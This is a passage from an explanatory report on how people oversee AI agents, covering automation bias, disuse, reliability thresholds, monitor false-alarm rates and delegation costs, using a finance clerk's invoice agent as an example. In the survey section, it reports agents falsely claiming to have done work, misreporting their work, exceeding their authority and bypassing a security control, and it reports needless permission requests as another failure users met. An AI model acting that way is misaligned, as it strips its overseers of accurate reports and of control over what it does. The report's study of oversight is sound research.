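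Office workers get less feedback than participants did in many of these experiments. When a participant corrected a gauge, the pointer returned to the centre at once. A clerk who accepts a wrong invoice may hear about it weeks later, when a supplier complains, or never. Slow feedback should weaken the shift in criterion that Caruso and colleagues describe, so laboratory figures may exaggerate that part of the problem. But slow feedback also hides the agent's true error rate, which makes unwarranted trust harder to correct. If the agent visibly crashes, the clerk may pay closer attention for a while, but silent defects give no such prompt.

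Looking also reveals less when the system is an AI agent. The participants could see at a glance that a pointer had moved, and they knew what a fault looked like. An agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed in advance. A clerk may stare at a wrong invoice and notice nothing, because the error is in a purchase order the clerk hasn't opened, and eye tracking would still record diligent monitoring. For work like this, the standard has to specify which evidence the overseer consults, because looking at the output often is not enough.

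The agent usually reports that it has finished the task successfully, and it sends the same message when it has made a mistake it didn't detect. Some products also highlight doubtful passages for the reviewer. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested a similar arrangement in simulated air traffic control, where one layer of automation directed the operator's attention and another did more of the job itself. The attention layer could help people catch a failure of the other layer, but it made matters worse when both failed together. Joint failures seem likely when the same model does the work and chooses what to highlight, because whatever led it to match the wrong purchase order may also lead it to mark the match as safe.

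It is less clear whether the alternating group's success would carry over to people overseeing AI agents. An agent's reliability also varies between types of task and whenever the vendor updates the model, and this might keep an overseer alert. But participants could tell that the gauge software had changed, because its reliability shifted by a large amount at short intervals and its failures were easy to recognise. An agent that gets routine invoices right and complex ones wrong may write up both in the same confident prose. Its reliability will then appear constant unless the clerk catches enough of the errors to see the difference.

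## Automation bias when the system gives a wrong answer

The people who missed faults in the cockpit experiments may have been looking elsewhere, but a clerk can also look at the evidence and still accept a wrong answer. Suppose the agent matches an invoice for forty chairs to a purchase order for forty desks because the supplier and the total are the same. The clerk opens both documents, reads "chairs" on one and "desks" on the other, and approves the match because the agent has marked it correct.

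In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this tendency automation bias, which means relying on a system's output instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. A clerk who approves the match without opening the purchase order shows both automation bias and complacency, having checked too little. The clerk who read both documents checked everything the job required but weighed it wrongly.

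A commission error is acting on a system's wrong output, such as paying for the chairs because of the bad match. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. If the agent leaves a duplicate invoice off its list of duplicates, a clerk who relies on the list will pay the supplier twice. Software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans can also cause omission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which the software's wrong prompts led people reading scans to miss cancers they had identified without it.

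Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people ran a simulated environmental control process with an aid that gave correct diagnoses over several trials. The aid then unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group none. The group with no diagnosis took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much further in the group with the wrong diagnosis.

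This need not conflict with Foroughi and colleagues' finding that people overlooked misses more often than false alarms, because those misses left nothing on the screen to notice. Someone waiting for a diagnosis from the system will notice when none arrives and can then make one themselves. An agent is therefore fairly safe when it reports "no match found", but not when it leaves a duplicate off its list.

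### People who check the evidence and still follow the aid

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and the other 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, which they could test by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The experimenters warned these 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

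The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 unaided students identified it.

Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading needed to expose the error. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

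To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked the students what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

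Five people is a very small sample, and people who have just made a decision may misremember the evidence as supporting it. But 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall the readings they had checked, so the questions were not too hard. It may therefore be fairly rare for a clerk to notice the mismatch between chairs and desks and approve the match anyway. Clerks probably more often open both documents and read them as agreeing. A log of opened documents would show a complete check in both cases.

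### Telling bias from reasonable deference

Anyone who follows a good but imperfect aid will sometimes repeat its mistakes. Suppose a clerk working alone matches 80 invoices in 100 correctly, an AI agent matches 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 72 invoices and both wrong on two. Only the agent is right on 18, and only the clerk is right on eight. The number matched correctly in the end depends on whose answer the clerk chooses for those 26 invoices.

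| What the clerk does | Follows the agent when it is right (of 18) | Follows the agent when it is wrong (of 8) | Correct matches in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the agent | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Always follows the agent | 18 | 8 | 90 |
| Investigates each disagreement | 15 | 2 | 93 |

A clerk who always follows the agent loses eight correct answers but gains 18. Without further evidence, always following the agent is the best policy, because it is right in 69 per cent of the disagreements. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin would halve the losses, but it would also halve the gains, so the overall result would be worse. A count of the times someone followed a wrong answer therefore doesn't establish automation bias.

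The clerk who investigates does better because he or she can often tell right advice from wrong, following the agent 83 per cent of the time when it is right and 25 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Each of the other three clerks follows it equally often in both cases. To find automation bias, we therefore have to compare how often people follow right and wrong advice, and ask whether the evidence they had would have let them do better. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study had such evidence, since nearly all of those without an aid used it to find the fault.

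### Experts who answer before seeing the advice

This comparison is easiest to make when people commit to an answer before they see the system's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. The system, built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, was right about seven times in eight, and the researchers planted none of its errors.

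The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64 per cent). When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 per cent). The doctors could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, though perhaps not by judging the advice itself. People tend to be less sure of their own answers when those answers are wrong, and may defer more readily when unsure.

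The doctors would have scored higher, at about 87 per cent, if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. On these questions, rejecting good advice lowered their score more than accepting bad advice did, because it left 61 mistakes uncorrected, while accepting bad advice changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

The citations seem to have made wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. But they did not vary the citations experimentally, and doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so doctors who were already persuaded may have been more likely to call a passage supportive.

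If an AI is seldom wrong, the measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on which cases are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong output in 93 of the 120, but counting all 93 would overstate the bias, because in 81 of them the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI. They changed a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 readings, and changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477.

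When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right unaided, the pathologist gave up the right diagnosis in at least three in ten readings (12 of at most 39). That is not far from the 35 per cent among Chanda and colleagues' doctors, so the pathologists don't seem to have been much better at resisting wrong advice. The 12 readings are a tiny share of the 5,264 in total because the AI was accurate, so pathologists had few opportunities to follow it into a mistake.

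*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable balance. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers did not plant any of these errors. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

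By that standard, experts who switched to the AI's side corrected 29 errors and gave up 38 right answers, although their estimates moved closer to the true percentages on average. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. This is a share of all 560 aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and automation bias could not occur. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts vary a good deal when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and a second unaided look might also have pushed some estimates across the threshold.

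### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who write the wrong answers themselves can control how often and how the system fails. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables and had planted errors in four of them, so the supposed AI was 43 per cent accurate.

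Workers spotted 82 per cent of the figures with a copying mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those where the error lay in which emissions were counted. On another table, 79 per cent of workers rejected a correct figure, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

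Nobody judged the tables without an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many correct judgements the suggestions changed. When workers rejected correct figures, the cause was a lack of knowledge rather than deference to the AI, and the same lack of knowledge probably explains many of the wrong figures they accepted. The figures from the wrong year or category are better evidence of bias, because workers only had to read the table correctly to catch them and still missed nearly a quarter.

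*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

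*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with about 90 per cent for those with error-free ones. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't separate doctors who gave up a right diagnosis from those who would have been wrong on their own and only lacked good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

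There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot. The researchers looked for signs that these doctors were adopting its assessments, but a classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison doesn't isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, and it could easily miss occasional deference to a bad assessment among thousands of ordinary sentences.

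### What makes people more or less likely to follow a wrong answer

Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one from the system. These workers rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made workers more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at telling right from wrong. That reluctance would still do harm where missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct figure.

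People also check less when checking takes more effort. Students tested by Manzey and colleagues opened 98 per cent of the necessary readings when a fault was simple to verify, but took only 91 per cent of the necessary steps when it was complex.

The evidence conflicts on whether seeing a system fail early helps people catch its later errors. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. Two of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones until then. After the early failure, the students who worked longest slowly regained trust in the aid but kept checking nearly everything. In Beck and colleagues' study, however, workers who began with three wrong figures did no better on the remaining tables than those who began with three right ones. Feedback may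 explain the difference. The warning light stayed red when a student ordered the wrong repair, but the workers seem to have had no signal when they accepted a wrong figure.

Time pressure had mixed effects in Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology experts, who had a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts gave up right answers 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. But under time pressure they moved about 54 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate, compared with 48 per cent otherwise, and the resulting wrong answers were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which reliance fell.

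Experienced people generally defer less to the system, which helps when it is wrong but can also lead them to ignore good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest sign that experts are also better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures were 20 and 45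 per cent, so even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

Beck and colleagues also surveyed some of their workers about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who liked AI missed more errors, while the sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct figures. But the experiment favoured sceptics because most of the scored figures were wrong. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent, and one who accepted every figure would have scored 43. If the agent were right nine times in ten, the first worker would score 10 per cent and the second 90. These results therefore don't show that sceptics are better at overseeing a fairly reliable agent.

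Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A clerk who accepts a wrong match from a system might accept it just as readily from a colleague.

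### From single answers to an agent's work

These experiments are closest to an agent that proposes one match at a time, with the invoice and purchase order side by side. A clerk reviewing a finished batch seldom has their own answer to defend, since the department delegated the matching so that nobody would have to do it. The greater danger is then that the clerk will never form a judgement, rather than that the agent will overturn a correct one. The students tested by Manzey and colleagues are a better comparison for this clerk, because the aid's diagnosis was on screen before they looked at any readings.

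An agent can also supply the kind of support that doctors found persuasive in the study by Chanda and colleagues. For example, it might attach the purchase order to each match. An order from the right supplier for the right amount looks convincing even if it is for the wrong goods. The clerk has to check whether the document proves the match, which takes longer than confirming that it is relevant.

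The planted errors were also more common than an agent's errors would be near the limit of its reliability. They made up 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions, half of the flawed set of recommendations to doctors, and 57 per cent of the scored emissions figures. The finance department's agent is wrong one time in ten. In visual search, people are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. If people are likewise more reluctant to object to an agent's work when its errors are rare, the clerk may accept a larger share of the agent's errors than these participants did.

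## Disuse and the reliability below which help does harm

Disuse means ignoring or abandoning a system that would have improved the result, as when a clerk trusts the invoice agent too little and wastes its good work. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, takes the term from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who contrasted it with misuse, or relying on automation too much. A clerk who does that lets the agent's errors into the accounts. Rejecting a system isn't always disuse, because a clerk who matches 95 invoices in 100 correctly may well do better without an agent that matches 60.

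One product can lead to both overreliance and disuse, even among the same users. The dermatology doctors whom Chanda and colleagues tested sometimes gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones, but more often kept wrong answers that it would have corrected. Different users can also have opposite problems. Schuler describes an analysis of seven alarm experiments by James Bliss, in which some participants responded to every alarm and others ignored all of them when half or fewer were true. If one clerk accepts everything the agent produces and another redoes everything, the department's average acceptance rate is 50 per cent, which hides both problems. The problem can also vary by task. A clerk who has seen the agent crash on foreign invoices may stop using it for domestic ones, while still approving its complex matches because they look tidy.

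### The crossover point

An unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated the reliability below which this happens, using 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect diagnostic aid, such as a fault alarm, and people working without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid had made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70. Schuler says this figure is based on 20 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, say it is based on 16 and give the 0.70 estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77.

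Rein and colleagues did a more formal version for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show radar controllers the warnings of a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Whether a result is statistically significant depends partly on how many people took part, so they used the size of each effect instead. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained

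d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72, so the data can't rule out that an aid helps even when it is wrong more often than right. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and the same research group ran both of them with very similar tasks. Without those two studies there would be no crossover point to estimate.

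Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. An aid that was right 67 per cent of the time helped people enormously in an artificial visual search (d of about 3), while one that was right 64 per cent of the time made people worse at operating simulated unmanned aircraft (d between −0.4 and −0.8). In every comparison that showed harm, people had other tasks at the same time, so workload may matter as much as reliability.

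Both analyses included only aids whose users could see all the underlying data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Such users can, in principle, ignore a bad aid and lose nothing. But Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that some people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 0.75, even if they would do better without it.

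Measured reliability also depends on what one counts. Rein and colleagues found that the aviation program was well above the crossover point if they credited it for the many aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone, but below even the bottom of the interval if they did not. An agent's measured reliability per action would rise in the same way if its maker counted every file the agent opened without incident.

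For these reasons, 0.70 is a poor threshold for deciding whether to use an AI agent. A more basic difference is that a diagnostic aid advises someone who is doing the task anyway, while an agent does the task in that person's place. Whether the agent helps therefore depends on how long its work takes to check and repair, which neither analysis measured.

### Checking more as reliability falls

Schuler's own meta-analysis examines behaviour instead of performance. It covers 22 studies in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing a second task. Where possible, it separates people who accepted the aid's judgement blindly from those who first checked it against the evidence. The relevant measure of reliability is the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value) or, when the aid is silent, the share of silences during which nothing is wrong.

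People sensibly checked less as alarms and silences became more reliable. For each percentage point by which the share of true alarms rose, the rate of acting on alarms without checking rose by about 0.74 points, and the rate of checking fell by about 0.52. For silences, the rate of accepting them without checking rose by 0.89 points and the rate of checking fell by 0.90. In the fitted lines, accepting without checking becomes more common than checking above a reliability of roughly 70 per cent for alarms and 60 per cent for silences.

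Schuler notes that the first of these figures is close to Wickens and Dixon's 0.70, and suggests that people check at about the right times. The evidence seems too weak to support that. The first figure is the share of alarms that are true, while 0.70 is the share of all cases that an aid gets right, and the two can differ widely when faults are rare. The checking data also come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences.

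People tend to ignore far fewer unreliable alarms when they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments from 2014 in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When few alarms were true and participants could not verify them, they ignored many, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When they could look up the evidence, they ignored far fewer, even if looking it up took more effort. A heavier workload led them to ignore alarms again. Some disuse may therefore be a reasonable response to having no time or means to check.

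### False alarms against misses

Two aids with the same overall reliability can affect people very differently, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley showed in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter of the students had no alarm, a quarter had a perfect one, and the rest had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of trials. For half of this last group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the other half, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

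Students who got false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.8 seconds for those with no alarm and 0.9 for those whose alarm missed failures. They were also worse than the students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings, while those whose alarm missed failures were not measurably worse.

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back while it is silent. The misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more and steered worse, but when the alarm did sound they responded as quickly as students with the perfect one. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms steered badly even before it had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge, although the alarm had never missed a failure.

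Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so judge the whole system to be poor. This can't be the full explanation if Bartlett and McCarley (2018) are right, in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, that the difference can persist when both kinds of error are equally easy to notice.

False alarms aren't always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with an alert for nearby aircraft that was right 75 per cent of the time. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers, pilots complied with it less but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. Fewer than three in ten alerts were false at that setting, compared with more than four in ten in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. A moderate number of false alarms may be tolerable even if a large number is not.

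An AI agent's equivalent of a false alarm is a warning about an action that was fine or a needless request for permission, and its equivalent of a miss is a defect that nothing flags. The clerk sees every false alarm but only some of the misses, so false alarms probably affect the clerk's opinion of the product more than misses do.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a monitoring program reviews each of the agent's actions and warns the clerk about any that look wrong. It catches 95 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. One action in a hundred is bad. In 10,000 actions, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

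In general, if p is the base rate of bad actions, h the share of them that the monitor catches, and f the share of good actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of warnings that are true = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The same monitor does much better where errors are common.

| Share of work that is bad | Warnings per 1,000 items | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 16% |
| 10% | 140 | 68% |
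| 40% | 410 | 93% |

The monitor judges 95 per cent of items correctly in every row, well above any estimate of the crossover point. Yet in the first row, a clerk who believed every warning would be wrong five times in six. Air traffic control has had this problem for decades, and Wickens and Colcombe cite conflict detectors whose alarms were false well over half the time. Catching more of the bad actions would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all of them, only 17 per cent of its warnings would be true. To make half the warnings true, its maker would have to cut the share of good actions it flags from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

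A clerk who learns to dismiss these warnings is behaving much as Schuler's analysis would predict, but may still be making a mistake. The monitor reduces the number of actions the clerk has to look at to find a bad one from a hundred, on average, to about six. If each look takes a minute and the clerk can recognise a bad action on seeing it, investigating the warnings is worthwhile whenever a bad action would take more than about six minutes to put right. Ignoring them in that case is disuse, though it is sensible if bad actions are trivial.

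### Getting too little from a good aid

People also tend to underuse excellent aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had people judge whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The task was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. Bartlett and McCarley then calculated how well participants would have done if they had combined their own judgement with the aid's in each of seven ways, from weighting the two ideally to tossing a coin whenever the two disagreed. The actual results came closest to the two least efficient methods.

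If a person and an aid have sensitivities d′₁ and d′₂ and make independent errors, the best sensitivity they can reach together is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Suppose the person alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the aid is right 93 per cent of the time, and neither favours one answer. With ideal weighting, they would be right about 95.5 per cent of the time together. If the person accepted every answer from the aid, they would be right 93 per cent of the time, which achieves most of the possible gain. If the person gave both judgements equal weight, tossing a coin whenever they disagreed, they would be right 86.5 per cent of the time, which achieves less than half of it.

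*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended the finding to a search for knives in X-ray images, again with a 93 per cent reliable aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people used each other's judgements considerably more efficiently than people used an aid's, so the problem isn't simply that people are bad at combining two opinions.

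The loss seems to grow as the aid improves. In a 2021 experiment described by Schuler, the aids were between 60 and 96 per cent reliable, and people used the less reliable ones more efficiently. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 people, states the same conclusion in its subtitle. Giving an aid little weight is nearly right when its accuracy is close to chance, but wasteful when it is almost always correct. People in the 2021 experiment still did better with a highly reliable aid than alone, but they gained a smaller share of the benefit it could have provided.

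These results seem hard to reconcile with automation bias. One possible explanation is that people who looked at the dots had formed their own impression, which a clerk reviewing a finished batch seldom has. If so, a programmer with firm views about how to write a function is more likely to show this kind of disuse.

### Giving up on a system after seeing it fail

Disuse can also start with a single bad experience. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to stake money on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

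Seeing errors doesn't always have this effect. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. They accepted its advice more often as the experiment went on. When the aid's reliability changed partway through, however, a fall reduced people's use of it more than a rise increased it. Schuler also reviews a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in which people's compliance with a 75 per cent reliable aid and their reliance on it both improved over two to four days. Errors may have put people off less in these later experiments because they could overrule the aid case by case, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to commit once to either the algorithm or human judgement.

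One failure is weak evidence that an agent is unreliable. An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first ten. Three failures in the first five tasks would be much stronger evidence, since such an agent has a below 1 per cent chance of failing at least three times in five.

The best evidence about agents themselves comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). The researchers identified 23 ways agents had let users down from Reddit posts, such as claiming to have done work they hadn't or running on without making progress. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of these failures, reported whether they had experienced them, and rated how willing they would be to delegate again.

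Users who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined it, by almost a point on a five-point scale. They also thought the failure was less serious and easier to notice. Algorithm aversion would suggest the opposite, but Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent agent users, so anyone who had given up after a bad failure was unlikely to be in the sample. The ratings also describe what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

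Few of the users' plans involved abandoning agents. Rewriting the instructions was the most common change they proposed, at 36 per cent of the longer-term remedies. Users tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check more by hand after it misreported its work. One user discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix personally, and from then on reviewed every edit instead of trusting the agent's summary. That user still rated the failure only slightly serious and expected to delegate again.

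People were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, with an average rating of 2.1 out of 5. They considered unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious failures, which suggests that needless interruptions may bother experienced agent users less than one would expect from the alarm experiments. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the individual figures are rough.

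Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, a clerk may stop using the agent over a crash that wastes five minutes but keep using it after a silent defect that wastes a day.

### When dropping an agent is the right decision

Delegating pays if it saves more minutes than it uses up. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Instructing and supervising the agent takes s minutes, and v is the verification cost, the time needed to establish whether the output is right. The agent is right with probability R and the overseer notices a share d of its errors. Repairing an error that the overseer notices takes r minutes, and an uncaught error costs L minutes later on. People make mistakes too, so let e be the share of tasks that end in an uncaught error when someone does them by hand. Delegating saves time on average if

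T + eL > s + v + (1 − R)[dr + (1 − d)L]

The left side is the time and damage from doing the task by hand, and the right side is the time and damage from delegating it, including repairs and errors that nobody catches. The condition simplifies to R > v/T when the overseer catches every error and redoes the task after each one, instructions take no time, and people make no mistakes.

The finance department's agent gets 97 per cent of routine invoices right but only 25 per cent of complex ones. Suppose the clerk needs a minute to instruct the agent, catches 60 per cent of its errors, and leaves an error in 2 per cent of the invoices done by hand. Suppose also that an uncaught error takes an hour to sort out.

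| | Routine invoice | Complex invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do it by hand | 10 min | 40 min |
| Time to check the agent's version | 2 min | 10 min |
| Time to repair a caught error | 10 min | 40 min |
| Average total by hand | 11.2 min | 41.2 min |
| Average total if delegated | 3.9 min | 47.0 min |

The clerk should go on delegating routine invoices and take back the complex ones. Dropping the agent because of its record on complex invoices would be disuse, and would waste about seven minutes on each routine invoice. On these figures, the clerk would save slightly more time by not checking routine invoices at all, since errors in them are very rare and fairly minor.

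For complex invoices, delegation breaks even at a reliability of about 0.37, far below the crossover point for alarms. That threshold is very sensitive to how long errors take to sort out and how long checking takes. If an uncaught error takes ten hours to sort out instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.84. If an error still takes one hour but checking takes as long as doing the invoice by hand, the agent has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. No plausible improvement in the model would then make much difference, and the department would do better to look for a quicker way to check.

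Supervision can also use up the time an agent saves. One Reddit user, paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, watched nearly everything an agent did because it strayed from instructions so often, and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. Dropping the agent was the right decision for that user, whatever its benchmark success rate. An agent that runs unattended for an hour takes little of its user's time, but if the user has to keep checking whether it is stuck, the time spent checking counts toward s. Of the 17 survey participants who considered the failure in which an agent keeps running without making progress, 11 had experienced it.

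Minutes are a poor measure of some losses, such as a leak of customers' bank details. A single failure of that kind can justify withdrawing the agent's access at once, because it shows that L is much larger than anyone had assumed, even if it provides little evidence about R. The user may still be able to delegate the same task with narrower permissions.

Someone who drops an agent also stops learning about it. The clerk who now does complex invoices by hand won't find out if the next version gets 80 per cent of them right. The department could test the new version on complex invoices the clerk has already completed, compare its answers with the clerk's, and keep its results out of the accounts.

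## How many errors people catch in an agent's finished work

Whether delegating is worthwhile depends partly on the share of an agent's errors that the overseer notices. The examples so far have usually assumed that the finance clerk notices 60 per cent. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this share for people reviewing a coding agent's work. It varies greatly with the kind of error, and in the most detailed experiment it was below half for silent defects.

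### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Most tasks involved gym records, such as members' charges and class registers. Participants read a list of requirements and asked the agent for the code, which it wrote straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Before handing in their work they had to pass automatic checks, but they were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

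Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it had a silent defect but still passed the checks, and in the last two it had an obvious defect, failed the checks, and included a comment explaining the problem. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, one of each kind per round, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second.

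The study produced usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants noticed the defect in 32 of them (45 per cent) and fixed it in 28 (39 per cent). The results for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent.

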